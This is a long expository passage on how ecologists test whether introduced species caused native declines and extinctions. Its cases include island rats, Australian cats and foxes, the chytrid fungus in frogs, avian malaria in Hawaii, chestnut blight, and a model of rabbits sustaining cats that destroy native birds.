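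Such releases seem to be exceptions. McCreless and colleagues found that most native groups faced greater risk on islands with both cats and rats than on islands with rats alone. If cats usually protected native animals by controlling rats, the risk should be lower on islands with both.

After recent removals on some islands, native birds have increased or been recorded again. On Lord Howe Island, off eastern Australia, workers laid poison for ship rats and house mice in 2019. The island's woodhen, a flightless rail, increased from about 250 birds to more than 1,000 within a few years. On Floreana, in the Galápagos, a campaign against rats and cats began in 2023. Two years later, researchers reported finding the Galápagos rail, which nobody had recorded there since Charles Darwin's visit in 1835. The birds may have flown in from another island, or a few may have survived unnoticed.

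### Whether people have exaggerated the damage

The view that rats cause extinctions was once a minority one. At a symposium in 1976, twelve years after the rescue on Big South Cape, many leading ecologists still did not believe that rats had caused the extinctions there. They treated introduced mammals as part of the natural system and blamed the loss of native birds mainly on habitat destruction and fragmentation.

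Opponents of poisoning campaigns later argued that the evidence that rats caused extinctions was poor. Rats often arrived with people who also hunted, burned forest and brought other animals. Nobody saw most of the early extinctions, and some native species have lived with rats for centuries.

David Towns, Ian Atkinson and Charles Daugherty answered these objections in a 2006 review, *Have the harmful effects of introduced rats on islands been exaggerated?* They drew on video recordings, plots fenced to keep rats out, local rat control and changes after eradications, as well as the timing of extinctions. They concluded that all three rat species suppress some forest plants, and they linked the rats to declines or extinctions of flightless invertebrates, ground-dwelling reptiles, land birds and burrowing seabirds.

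Their reply is convincing that rats can do serious harm, but less so about any particular extinction from centuries ago, because an experiment on one island can't show what killed a bird on another. The critics also have a point that some native birds can live alongside rats. Bellbirds, which retreated to the southern end of Big South Cape, remain common in parts of mainland New Zealand where ship rats live. Falla's balance was possible for bellbirds, but the bush wren had no population left elsewhere.

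## Tests of whether an invader caused a decline

An invader may be common where native species have declined, even if it didn't cause the decline. Introduced grasses, for instance, often spread where people have grazed livestock or suppressed fires. Ecologists call an invader a driver if it caused the natives' decline, and a passenger if it only benefits from the change that caused the decline.

Surveys alone often can't show whether an invader caused a decline or whether the same conditions favored the invader and harmed the native species. Elizabeth Farnsworth found that the decline of rare plants across New England depended on habitat disturbance and on how people managed each site. Invasive plants tended to grow under the same conditions, so a survey that recorded only the invaders would have made them look responsible.

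MacDougall and Turkington (2005), in *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?*, used a more direct test. If competition from an invader is holding native plants back, removing the invader should let them recover. If the invader is a passenger, removing it should make little difference, because whatever harmed the natives is still there.

### Removing grasses from an oak savanna

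MacDougall and Turkington ran their experiment in the Garry oak meadows of south-western Canada. Raphael Didham and four colleagues reviewed it in *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?* (2005). They report that alien plants made up 55–75% of the local species and 80–90% of the plant mass. The aliens appeared to have outcompeted the natives, but the natives could also have declined because people had destroyed at least 95% of the original habitat and suppressed fires for a long time.

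Two alien grasses, Kentucky bluegrass and cocksfoot, made up about 50–80% of the plant cover. The researchers mowed some plots, weeded both grasses out of others, and left control plots alone. They continued the treatments for three years and recorded the number and abundance of native species in each plot.

Both treatments quickly reduced total plant growth, and broad-leaved perennials gradually replaced the grasses as the dominant plants. Most of the new growth came from natives already in the plots. Very few new perennials established, and almost half of the resident species kept the same cover or lost some. The grasses therefore seemed to be more passengers than drivers of the decline.

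In a second experiment, the researchers sowed native seeds. A few seedlings survived under dense alien grass, and significantly more survived without it. As in Seabloom's Californian grassland, natives were missing partly because too few seeds arrived, although competition also reduced survival. The grasses may have helped some natives by keeping alien trees and shrubs from taking over the open ground.

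Three years is a short time for perennial plants, and many other alien species remained in the plots. Didham and colleagues also warn that an invader can change a place permanently. If the grasses had eliminated some natives decades earlier and left no seeds of them, weeding would have produced the same result. Recovery after a removal is therefore good evidence that the invader was suppressing natives, but a lack of recovery is weaker evidence that it was harmless.

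### When an invader and habitat change act together

The weeding did help some natives, such as common camas, a bulb that produced more flower heads in weeded plots on shallow soil. Didham and colleagues therefore treat drivers and passengers as the two ends of a range. In between, the invader and the habitat change both harm natives, and each can make the other worse.

Suppose that clearing the undergrowth alone would reduce a population of 100 native birds by 20, and that introduced cats alone would do the same. If the two together remove 40 birds, their effects are additive. But if cats hunt better on cleared ground, the two together might remove 70. Removing the cats would then bring back 50 birds, and so would restoring the undergrowth, so separate experiments could correctly attribute 50 of the 70 losses to each cause.

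Kenneth Petren and Ted Case found that the common house gecko in Hawaii ate enough insects to cause a native gecko to decline, but only where people had altered the habitat so that the insects gathered in clumps. *Interactive effects of habitat modification and species invasion on native species decline* (Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues, 2007) describes growing evidence that land use and introduced species interact in complex ways.

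The first cause of a decline may also have stopped before anyone runs an experiment. Gurevitch and Padilla asked whether zebra mussels would have harmed native mussels as much if people had not already depleted them. Removing zebra mussels today could not answer that question.

### The dispute over Australia's mammals

Nobody can yet remove cats and foxes from the whole Australian mainland, so biologists have to combine small experiments with historical evidence. Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species since European colonization began in 1788, which is more than a third of the world's modern mammal extinctions. Cats arrived in 1788 and had spread across the continent by the 1890s. Foxes became established after introductions in the 1870s and now occupy about 70% of the continent.

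Wallach and Lundgren argue that expert opinion has been used in place of evidence that foxes and cats caused the losses. They list seven reviews of the damage and say that all seven rely on experts' judgements, including the disputed causes in the Red List. They also say that Doherty and colleagues had no evidence for 29 of the 38 species they linked to foxes, or for 46 of the 54 they linked to cats.

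They then gathered 331 studies of threatened Australian mammals. They found no supporting study with data on both predator and prey populations for 76% of the species supposedly threatened by foxes and 80% of those supposedly threatened by cats. For example, the government rates foxes and cats as a very high threat to the mountain pygmy possum, but the only evidence they found was possum remains in the predators' droppings, which show that predators ate possums but not whether possums are declining.

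This is a fair criticism of how confidently people have spoken about individual species. Wallach and Lundgren said "we do not know" what caused the extinctions. They named disease, land clearing and grazing as alternatives to the usual explanation, but did not claim to have disproved it.

John Woinarski and 25 colleagues replied in January 2026 in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*. They accept that nine of the 40 extinctions had other causes, though other introduced animals, such as ship rats and a predatory snake, contributed to at least five of those nine. They maintain that cats and foxes were strongly implicated in most of the rest. Woinarski and Doherty were also defending their own work, since both had led reviews that Wallach and Lundgren criticized.

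### Last sightings and arrival dates

A predator can't have caused an extinction that happened before it arrived. Wallach and Lundgren compared the last confirmed records of 164 local populations of 52 species with maps of when cats and foxes reached each area. They could not confirm that the predator arrived first for 43.6% of the populations whose loss experts had attributed to foxes, or for 19.6% of those attributed to cats.

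These percentages combine early records with imprecisely dated ones. For foxes, 35.4% of the last records came before the earliest estimated arrival, and another 8.2% were too imprecise to place before or after it. For cats, only 1.2% came before the earliest estimate and 18.4% were too imprecise, so the cat figure mostly reflects poor dating.

Woinarski and colleagues object that the last record of a species is a poor guide to when it died out. Few naturalists visited the remote areas where most of these mammals lived. Only 9 of the 178 cases that Woinarski's team counted in the supplementary data came from First Nations people, who often remembered animals surviving much later. Predators could also have arrived before anyone recorded them.

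Both errors make the predator seem to have arrived too late to be responsible. Suppose cats reached a district in 1870 but nobody recorded them until 1880, and a native mouse died out in 1910 but nobody recorded it after 1875. In the records, the mouse disappeared five years before the cats arrived, but it survived alongside them for 40 years.

Another limitation is that 53 of the 178 cases (30%) concern one species, the greater bilby, a burrowing marsupial that still survives. *Bilby*, a page in Wallach and Lundgren's online summary of the evidence, reports that the last records at 47 sites came an average of 40 to 111 years after cats arrived. Bilbies can live with cats at low densities, so their history is weak evidence of how cats affect more vulnerable mammals. Wallach and Lundgren also calculated averages by species, but their headline percentages give every population equal weight.

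Woinarski and colleagues reanalysed the data with a model that allowed for imprecise dates and repeated records of the same species. On average, the last records of the mammals came 41.1 years after cats arrived, with a 95% interval of 34.9 to 47.7 years. For foxes, the average was 4.1 years, with an interval of −2.5 to 11.4. That interval includes zero, so the records don't establish that the mammals usually survived past the arrival of foxes.

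The reply suggests that cats had eliminated some populations before foxes came, or that foxes killed too quickly for the records to show a gap. In New South Wales, bettongs (small relatives of kangaroos) disappeared from each district within five years of the foxes' arrival. Either explanation could be right, but an average gap near zero would also be unsurprising if foxes had played no part.

The timing is consistent with cats causing extinctions but is weak evidence that they did. Livestock, rabbits and changes in burning also affected much of Australia after colonization, and 41 years is long enough for another cause to have acted.

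Some eyewitness accounts are more specific. Charles Hoy, a museum collector, wrote in 1919 that wallabies had overrun the Tamworth district three years earlier but disappeared soon after foxes arrived. He was much closer to the events than someone comparing museum dates a century later, but he could have noticed the foxes and missed a disease.

### Predator control and correlations

Poisoning predators is closer to an experiment. Wallach and Lundgren report that 34% of baiting studies did not find the expected increase in threatened mammals, so about two-thirds did. They consider even the positive results weak because the positive studies did not record whether predator numbers had fallen. Woinarski and colleagues reply that many programmes fail to reduce predators enough, especially cats, which are less likely than foxes to take bait. A programme that leaves most of the cats alive can't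 test what would happen without them.

*Spatially explicit power analysis reveals challenges*, a 2026 study of fox baiting, illustrates how hard it is to tell whether an invader caused a decline. Foxes were less likely to occupy areas with many baits, while southern brown bandicoots and long-nosed potoroos were more likely to. But those areas also tended to be at higher elevations and farther from non-native vegetation, and neither native mammal became consistently more widespread.

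A stronger design is to count native animals before and after a removal, at both treated and untreated sites. Suppose native numbers rise from 20 to 60 where people remove predators and from 20 to 30 where they don't. Removal then accounts for 30 of the 40 extra animals at the treated site, while the other 10 would probably have appeared anyway, perhaps because of rain. Wallach and Lundgren found no study of cats or foxes that they thought met this standard.

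In a combined analysis of 45 data sets on 14 threatened mammals, places with more foxes had fewer threatened mammals, with a correlation of about −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. Foxes and threatened mammals had no clear correlation over time, and cats had no clear correlation with threatened mammals across places or over time.

Woinarski and colleagues argue that predators can do severe harm without producing a negative correlation between predator and prey numbers. In Australian deserts, predators and prey both multiply after rain. A site might have 10 cats and 100 native mice in a dry year, then 30 cats and 200 mice after rain. Both numbers rise, even if there would have been 400 mice after rain without cats. Predators may also be scarce where they have already eaten most of their prey, and the most vulnerable mammals are gone, so surveys cannot count them.

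These objections are reasonable, but if rain and habitat can hide the effect of cats, they can also produce a misleading correlation between foxes and declines.

### Islands and fences

Comparing places with and without cats and foxes gives clearer evidence. The reply lists four pairs of closely related mammals in which both species disappeared from the mainland. In each pair, one species survived because it also lived on islands that the predators had not reached.

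| Survived on islands | Extinct, with no island population |
|---|---|
| Greater stick-nest rat | Lesser stick-nest rat |
| Burrowing bettong | Desert bettong |
| Shark Bay bandicoot | Desert bandicoot |
| Rufous hare-wallaby | Central hare-wallaby |

Woinarski and colleagues point out that cats and foxes invaded the whole of these mainland ranges, while other threats varied from place to place. Wallach and Lundgren answer that islands differ from the mainland in more than their predators. For instance, an island could have protected its mammals from a mainland disease, and four pairs are too few to rule that out. On St Francis Island, however, people released cats to destroy a small native bettong, and the bettong disappeared.

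Wallach and Lundgren find a different pattern, in body size, more persuasive. In a plain-language account of their work, they write that most of the extinct species weighed between 35 grams and 5.5 kilograms, a suitable size for cats and foxes to eat. Some researchers dispute the pattern, but Wallach and Lundgren know of no other explanation for it.

Fenced reserves are a direct test of the predators' effects. Conservationists have cleared cats and foxes from 40 fenced sites on the mainland and moved vulnerable mammals into them. The burrowing bettong once lived across more than a million square kilometres of the mainland, then disappeared from all of it. Reintroductions have succeeded only inside fences, on land with no foxes and few or no cats. Woinarski, Ritchie and colleagues report in *Feral cats and foxes really have driven many Australian mammals to extinction* that threatened mammals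 almost always increase in havens and almost always decline at comparable sites outside.

Failed reintroductions can be evidence of why extinctions happened, though Wallach and Lundgren regard them as irrelevant. They object that released animals are a poor guide to wild populations and that native predators also cause reintroductions to fail. But if animals from the same source succeed inside a fence and fail in similar habitat just outside it, the stress of being moved can't explain the difference. A more serious complication is that some fenced reserves also exclude rabbits or dingoes.

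The *Bilby* page, however, describes a successful reintroduction to a fenced reserve that still contained cats, and eastern barred bandicoots have established populations on Victorian islands that have a few cats but no foxes. Cats and foxes are therefore not equally dangerous to every species.

Wallach and Lundgren also doubt that generalist predators would keep hunting prey that had become rare, since such predators usually switch to more common prey. But foxes that broke into some fenced areas killed more bettongs than they needed for food, reducing bettong populations by 36–77%, even where rabbits were 700 times as numerous.

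At sites with effective predator control, populations of Australia's most imperilled mammals grew by an average of 680% between 2000 and 2017, while populations exposed to the predators fell by 80%. Some of that growth would be expected in any small population introduced to empty habitat. The network of havens, including islands, covers only 3,761 square kilometres, or about 0.05% of Australia. The Biodiversity Council's *Cats and foxes did it* (2026), a press release from a group founded by 11 Australian universities, quotes Sarah Legge, a co-author of the reply, as putting the share at about 1%.

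The evidence that cats and foxes can eliminate vulnerable mammals is strong. The evidence that they caused any particular extinction is much weaker, because researchers can't compare how an extinct species, such as the desert bandicoot, fares inside and outside a fence. Woinarski and colleagues accept that fire, grazing, land clearing and the disappearance of dingoes contributed to some losses and probably made predation worse. Thick ground cover may allow some native mammals to survive alongside cats and foxes, so many of the extinctions may have had interacting causes.

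The dispute has continued, mostly in harsh terms. The same press release called Wallach and Lundgren's case "denialist" and said that no scientific journal should have published it. A library catalogue credits *Reigning cats and foxes* (2026), a magazine article from March, to Wallach and Lundgren, but the article's abstract summarizes their critics' case and does not answer it. In September, the Biodiversity Council's *Denialism doesn’t change the reality that roaming pet cats are a scourge* repeated that there was an overwhelming scientific consensus on the harm cats do. The fenced populations are a better answer than an appeal to consensus, which is unlikely to persuade people whose main complaint is that experts have relied on one another's opinions.

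### Ranking the tests

From weakest to strongest, the tests of whether an invader caused a decline rank roughly as follows:

1. Timing can rule out an invader that arrived after the loss, if the dates are reliable. A loss that came after the invader has many other possible causes.
2. Correlations between the numbers of invaders and natives use evidence from more places or years, but weather and habitat can create or hide them.
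3. Comparisons between places that the invader did and did not reach are better, especially if they cover many places or closely related species. The places may still differ in other ways.
4. Removal without untreated sites shows how natives respond to a known change, but they might have recovered anyway.
5. Removal with untreated sites for comparison, as in the oak savanna and the barred owl experiment, is the best evidence of what limits a native species now. Applying the result to an extinction a century ago still requires evidence that conditions then were similar.

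## Introduced diseases

Conservationists can clear rats from an island and see which species recover, but they can rarely remove a fungus from a mountain stream or a blood parasite from a forest full of mosquitoes. To show that an introduced disease caused a decline, biologists have had to infect captive animals, sample sites before and after the pathogen arrived, or search museum specimens for its DNA. They also have to explain how the disease kept spreading as its hosts became rare, since a pathogen that depends on one host species usually dies out before the host does.

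### The fungus that kills frogs

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* grows in the skin of amphibians. Frogs absorb water and salts through their skin, and a heavy infection disrupts that absorption. When Jamie Voyles and colleagues infected captive green tree frogs, the sodium and potassium in the frogs' blood fell until their hearts stopped.

The chytrid fungus doesn't depend on any one species to survive. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that biologists had found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species they had sampled. Its spores swim through water, tadpoles carry it in their mouthparts, and some adult frogs tolerate it. Tolerant species therefore act as reservoir hosts, which keep the fungus alive and can pass it to vulnerable species.

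Biologists saw frogs dying before they knew the cause. In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, Karen Lips describes returning in December 1996 to a protected site in Central America where the forest was intact and the weather perfect for frogs. Some frogs died in her team's hands, and the team found dozens more dead or dying over the next few weeks. Researchers identified the fungus responsible in 1998, and healthy frogs exposed to it in the laboratory developed the same disease.

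Lips and her colleagues then sampled frogs at El Copé, in Panama, before the fungus got there. They found no trace of it for several years, until it appeared in late 2004. Frogs began dying in large numbers within months. The site lost 30 of its 74 amphibian species, including five that nobody had yet named. The study had no control site, but similar die-offs had been moving across Central America towards El Copé for years, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

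McCallum and colleagues trace the fungus to the Korean peninsula and blame the amphibian trade for spreading it worldwide during the last century.

### How many amphibians it has harmed

In the largest estimate, *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) concluded that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, or 6.5% of those described. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had declined by more than 90%. A related fungus caused one of the 501 declines, that of the fire salamander.

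Declines were worst among large species, those closely tied to year-round water, and those in consistently wet places, where the fungus doesn't dry out. Species with large ranges did better, perhaps because some of their populations lived where conditions were bad for the fungus.

Declines peaked in the 1980s, at least a decade before anyone had identified the fungus, so Scheele's team had to infer most causes afterwards. They graded the evidence for each species, and had only an expert's opinion for 11.6% of them. For 83.8%, they had one or more kinds of indirect evidence, such as declines in other species at the same site. Only 23 species (4.6%) had been sampled well both before and after the decline.

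Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce these grades from the published data table. More than half of the species changed category, and many fell from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. In the columns that recorded the evidence, 22% of the cells were blank or unclear. For more than three-quarters of the 23 best-supported species, the cited references did not clearly confirm the grade. For 21 other species, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion.

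Scheele and his colleagues replied in their *Response to Comment* (2020) that the critics had mistaken part of the evidence for all of it. The columns showed only the common, easily classified kinds of evidence, whereas the grades drew on 454 references and, in some cases, on the judgement of people who knew the species. Many references were also published before the fungus was discovered, so they could not have mentioned it. For example, a 1989 study reported that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, and later research showed that chytrid disease was involved.

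The point about old references is good, but the reply doesn't give outsiders a way to check the experts' judgements. The figure of 90 extinctions is best read as an informed estimate, because nobody has demonstrated the cause for all 90. Both sides agree that the fungus has done severe harm.

*Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, an earlier study, used a stricter standard. It found that researchers had confirmed both the fungus and the illness in only 15%, or about 63, of the 421 amphibian species that the Red List described as threatened by chytrid disease. The fungus may still have affected the other 358, since researchers can't test, for example, a frog that disappeared in 1985 without leaving a specimen.

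### Recovery and resistance in frogs

In 2019, 60 of the 292 surviving species with known population trends showed early signs of recovery. Most of these signs were small increases in single populations. Scheele and colleagues estimated that a species that had declined by more than 90% had less than a one-in-ten chance of recovering.

Some species have recovered. *Moving Beyond the Host* describes a Costa Rican mountain frog that disappeared in the late 1990s and was listed by the IUCN as possibly extinct. Six years later, biologists found it breeding in large numbers at a few sites where the fungus was still present. The IUCN now lists it as Vulnerable, three categories below Extinct in the Wild.

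In Panama, Voyles and colleagues tested whether the fungus had become milder or the frogs had become more resistant. They reported in 2018 that the fungus was as deadly as before, but that in some species, skin secretions from wild frogs inhibited it better than secretions from captive frogs whose ancestors had never been exposed to it.

In California's Sierra Nevada, the fungus had eliminated most populations of a yellow-legged frog, but a few had survived and were increasing. Roland Knapp and colleagues moved resistant frogs from these populations to lakes where the species had disappeared. They reported in 2024 that many of the new populations had established despite the fungus. Using models, they estimated that many of these populations had a low risk of extinction over the next 50 years.

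Warmth can also help infected frogs. In another 2024 study, Anthony Waddle and colleagues gave infected green and golden bell frogs stacks of bricks that the sun had heated inside small greenhouses. Frogs that sheltered there cleared their infections and were more resistant to reinfection. But resistance helps only if some frogs survive long enough to pass it on, and a species confined to one stream may die out first.

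### Avian malaria in Hawaii

Avian malaria is caused by a parasite that needs mosquitoes to carry it from bird to bird. Hawaii had no mosquitoes until ships brought the southern house mosquito in about 1826. Migrating ducks and shorebirds may have carried malaria parasites to the islands for thousands of years without infecting the forest birds. The parasite, *Plasmodium relictum*, probably became established later, through imported birds.

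The parasite multiplies inside red blood cells and destroys them, so a heavily infected bird dies of anaemia. Birds that survive can stay infected for years, and mosquitoes can pick up the parasite from them. Because the mosquitoes bite many kinds of bird, the disease continues even where the most vulnerable species have almost disappeared.

In 1995, Carter Atkinson and colleagues tested how deadly avian malaria was to ʻiʻiwi, scarlet birds that belong to the honeycreepers, a group of finches found only in Hawaii. They let infected mosquitoes bite young ʻiʻiwi. A single bite killed 90% of the birds, and several bites killed all of them. Significantly fewer uninfected birds died. Nutmeg mannikins, which people had brought from Asia, did not become infected.

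This shows that malaria can kill a native bird, but not that it caused past extinctions. McCallum and colleagues note that at least 12 Hawaiian land bird species disappeared around 1900, about when people first detected malaria on the islands. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, suggest that the epidemics began in the early nineteenth century, when the mosquito arrived, but nobody recorded an epidemic at the time. Settlers were also clearing forest, rats were spreading, and the mosquitoes carried avian pox, a virus that also kills native birds. Any count of species lost to malaria alone would therefore be a guess.

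The best evidence from wild birds is that several honeycreepers that once lived in the lowlands now survive only in high forests, where cold slows the growth of both the mosquito and the parasite. The clearing of lowland forest can't fully explain this, because these birds are also missing from lower forests that are still standing. One honeycreeper, the Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, has become common again in some lowland forests on the island of Hawaiʻi, where many birds are infected but tolerate the parasite.

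The high refuge is shrinking as the climate warms. Birds on Kauai are especially exposed because the island's highest point is only about 1,600 metres above sea level, which limits how far uphill they can move. Atkinson and colleagues compared birds sampled there in the mid-1990s with birds sampled between 2007 and 2013. At 1,350 metres, the proportion infected rose from 2% to 19%.

Only 17 honeycreeper species survive, out of more than 50 known from sightings or bones. By 2023, biologists could find just five wild ʻakikiki, small grey honeycreepers from Kauai, although others lived in captivity. Fewer than 150 kiwikiu remained on Maui.

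To protect the birds, a partnership of government agencies and conservation groups began releasing male mosquitoes on Maui in late 2023 and later on Kauai. The males carry a strain of *Wolbachia*, a common insect bacterium, that prevents eggs from hatching when these males mate with local females. Male mosquitoes don't bite, so the releases can't spread malaria. The partners had released more than 40 million by mid-2025, but it was too early to know whether wild mosquitoes had declined enough to save the birds. The releases will probably have to continue for years, because surviving mosquitoes could quickly repopulate the forest.

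### Chestnut blight

An introduced fungus destroyed almost every mature American chestnut but did not drive the species extinct. It came to North America on imported Asian chestnuts, and people first noticed its effects in New York in 1904. Over the next half-century, it killed three to four billion trees.

The fungus enters through a wound and kills the living layer beneath the bark. When the dead patch encircles the trunk, everything above it dies. The roots usually survive because soil microbes attack the fungus. The roots then send up new shoots, which grow until the fungus infects them too, usually before they can produce nuts.

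The blight fungus can survive without large chestnuts because it also lives on dead bark and on some oaks. Wind, rain, insects and birds spread its spores. The cause of the blight was unusually easy to prove. Within a few years of the blight's discovery, William Murrill, a botanist in New York, isolated the fungus and produced the disease by putting it into healthy young chestnuts.

Harmony Dalgleish and colleagues estimated in 2016 that about 430 million American chestnuts were still alive, more than 80% of them with stems less than 2.5 centimetres thick. The species is functionally extinct because these shoots can't provide the timber, shade and yearly crop of nuts that the old trees did. A fatal skin infection kills the whole frog, which has no living rootstock to regrow from.

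Survival as shoots may only delay the American chestnut's extinction. Few shoots flower, so seedlings seldom replace roots that die from shade or browsing, and natural selection has little chance to spread resistance the way it did among the Californian frogs. In Europe, a virus that weakens the fungus has helped many chestnut trees recover, but it has spread poorly in eastern North America.

The death of the trees may also have eliminated other species. In 1978, Paul Opler listed seven moths that fed only on American chestnuts and might have gone extinct, though biologists later rediscovered at least one. MacPhee and Greenwood describe a clearer example from the Atlantic, where a wasting disease killed so much eelgrass that a limpet living on it disappeared. Someone counting the causes of extinctions could easily attribute such cases to habitat loss.

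### The rats of Christmas Island

Maclear's rat and the bulldog rat were native to Christmas Island, an isolated island of 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. Collectors found both species abundant in 1887. Black rats arrived by ship in 1899, and by 1908 both native species were apparently extinct.

People saw sick Maclear's rats crawling along footpaths just before the species disappeared. Herbert Durham, a parasitologist who visited the island, suspected that they had a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite, which fleas had carried from the black rats. The species later found in the museum specimens was *Trypanosoma lewisi*. Most black rats survive infection with it, so they could have kept spreading it even when few native rats were left. In Niger, 71% of black rats carry it, compared with 6% of native rodents, according to *Leishmania major and Trypanosoma lewisi infection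 in invasive and native rodents*.

A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, looked for the parasite's DNA in 21 museum specimens. They found it in six of the 18 rats collected after the black rats arrived and in none of the three collected before. They also tested an old idea that the native rats had interbred with black rats, and found that the supposed hybrids were black rats with unusual fur.

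The result supports Durham, but the evidence is weak. Repeat tests confirmed only three of the six positive results, and only one of those came from a Maclear's rat. All three early specimens were bulldog rats, and all the later native specimens were Maclear's rats, so the team could not compare either species before and after 1899. The three early specimens could also easily have tested negative by chance. If a third of bulldog rats had always carried the parasite, as a third of the later specimens did, three random animals would all test negative about 30% of the time.

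Maclear's rat is extinct, so no one can test whether the parasite would have killed it. The black rats might have eaten young native rats or competed with them for food. Wyatt and colleagues doubt this because black rats live beside Pacific rats on eight of the Marshall Islands, and because Christmas Island's native shrew was still alive in 1985. But Pacific rats disappeared from most of mainland New Zealand after European rats arrived, so rat species don't always coexist. The sick animals are good evidence that disease was involved. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* attributes both extinctions to black rats and disease together, and the evidence doesn't support a more specific conclusion.

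### Whether the counts miss disease

Disease is rarely listed as a cause of extinction. In 2006, Katherine Smith, Dov Sax and Kevin Lafferty found it listed for 31 of 833 extinctions since 1500, or less than 4%. It was also listed as a threat to 223 critically endangered species, about 8% of the total, though they found no conclusive evidence for this in most cases.

One reason for the low share is that amphibian extinctions are slow to be added to the Red List. It included only 37 by 2022, from all causes, so most of the 90 species that Scheele's team presumed lost to the fungus can't have been among them. If all 90 were added to the 2006 figures, and none was already counted, disease would have contributed to 121 of 923 extinctions, or 13%, which is more than three times the original share but still a small minority.

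The recorded causes of older extinctions are harder to correct. *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* notes that people did little long-term monitoring of amphibians before 1980 and blamed most of the few known declines on habitat loss. If a similar fungus had spread in 1850, nobody would have recognised it, and assessors might have left the cause blank or blamed whatever else was happening. McCallum and colleagues mention the still speculative suggestion that mange contributed to the collapse of mammals in Western Australia in the late nineteenth century.

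Even a certain diagnosis of disease may not identify the main cause of an extinction. The clearest known case of an infection killing the last members of a species is *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian snail. A parasite killed the last ones in a captive colony at London Zoo, but the introduced rosy wolfsnail had already wiped out the species in the wild.

Missed cases probably explain part of disease's low share of extinctions, but there is no good evidence that they explain most of the gap with predation. Bird extinctions are the best documented, and assessors would need to have missed disease in 88 of them for it to equal the 117 in which introduced predators played a part. Diseases also need unusual conditions to wipe out a whole species. MacPhee and Greenwood suggest that a pathogen would need a healthy carrier, easy transmission to all age groups, and a death rate of 50–75%. Even then,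 they expect extinction to require repeated outbreaks over several years.

Finding more diseases would be unlikely to make competition look more dangerous, because harm done by an unnoticed disease can be mistaken for the effect of competition. For instance, a biologist who didn't know that grey squirrels carry squirrelpox might blame all the harm they do to red squirrels on competition for food. Someone who saw only that one rat species arrived on Christmas Island and two others disappeared could easily have made the same mistake.

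## Introduced prey that sustain introduced predators

An introduced species can also eliminate a native one by feeding a predator that eats both. With more food, the predator multiplies and kills more of the native animals. Holt (1977), in *Predation, Apparent Competition, and the Structure of Prey Communities*, called this apparent competition, because one prey species thrives while another declines, as in ordinary competition.

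Holt argued that two prey species should reduce each other's numbers, whether or not they compete directly, if they share a generalist predator whose numbers depend on food. If a shortage of dens rather than food limits the number of cats, extra rabbits won't produce extra cats.

In resource competition, rabbits harm a native animal by eating the plants it needs, so killing the cats would not help it. In apparent competition, the rabbits harm it by sustaining the cats that eat it, and it would recover if the cats were gone, even if the rabbits stayed. The two are easy to confuse in the field. Holt discussed two examples where ecologists first used direct competition to explain why species lived in separate habitats, and later used shared predation.

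### How rabbits can eliminate birds

In 2000, Franck Courchamp, Michel Langlais and George Sugihara modelled an island with native birds, introduced rabbits and introduced cats. They called the result hyperpredation, a strong form of apparent competition in which abundant introduced prey sustain a predator that destroys a scarcer native. Holt's equations give a simple version:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = rB\left(1 - \frac{B}{K_B}\right) - aCB$$

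$$\frac{dR}{dt} = sR\left(1 - \frac{R}{K_R}\right) - hCR$$

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = C(eaB + ehR - m)$$

$B$, $R$ and $C$ are the numbers of birds, rabbits and cats. The birds' growth rate $r$, carrying capacity $K_B$ and the attack rate $a$ have the same meanings as in the basic predator model, and $s$, $K_R$ and $h$ are the equivalents for rabbits. Each animal eaten produces $e$ new cats, and cats die at the rate $m$. Rabbits do not appear in the equation for birds, so they can affect birds only by changing the number of cats.

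To find out whether the birds survive, first suppose that they are almost gone. The cats then live on rabbits, and their numbers hold steady when $ehR = m$, which leaves $m/eh$ rabbits. The rabbits must also be breeding just fast enough to replace those the cats kill, which gives the number of cats:

$$C^* = \frac{s}{h}\left(1 - \frac{m}{ehK_R}\right)$$

A small bird population living among $C^*$ cats grows at $r - aC^*$ per head, so it dies out if $C^*$ is greater than $r/a$. *Persistent prey species in the Lotka–Volterra apparent competition system* proves that equations of this kind always settle at a single equilibrium, so above that threshold the birds die out even if they are numerous when the rabbits arrive.

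In the earlier examples, a predator population with nothing else to eat settled at about 19 animals and left 250 birds, while 50 predators with other food eliminated the birds. Rabbits can be that other food. This example keeps the earlier values ($r$ = 0.5, $K_B$ = 1,000, $a$ = 0.02, $e$ = 0.1 and $m$ = 0.5) and assumes that the rabbits have a growth rate of 2 a year and are as easy to catch as the birds. The outcome depends on how many rabbits the island could feed.

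| Rabbits the island could feed | Birds | Rabbits | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0 | 19 |
| 300 | 23 | 227 | 24 |
| 500 | 0 | 250 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 250 | 88 |

The birds die out if the island can feed more than about 333 rabbits. With 50 cats, the bird population would fall from 250 to one in about 11 years. With rabbits but no cats, the island would have 1,000 birds. The last two rows have the same number of rabbits because the extra rabbit food ends up supporting more cats instead of more rabbits, so someone counting only rabbits would miss the growing danger to the birds.

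Courchamp and his colleagues considered two advantages that rabbits have from a long history with predators: they breed fast and are good at avoiding capture. Avoiding capture had the larger effect. The simple equations suggest one reason, which is that when rabbits are harder to catch, more of them survive to breed, and they can feed more cats. On the island that could feed 2,000 rabbits, halving the rate at which a cat catches them raises the number of cats from 88 to 150. Courchamp's team concluded that few native animals would have the rapid breeding, large carrying capacity and defensive behaviour needed to survive.

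Bate and Hilker, in *Rabbits protecting birds*, argue that rabbits may cause less hyperpredation than earlier models implied, or none at all. If the number of cats stayed the same, rabbits could even protect birds by keeping the cats busy. *Rabbits killing birds revisited* (2006) corrected problems in how earlier models were built and still found hyperpredation.

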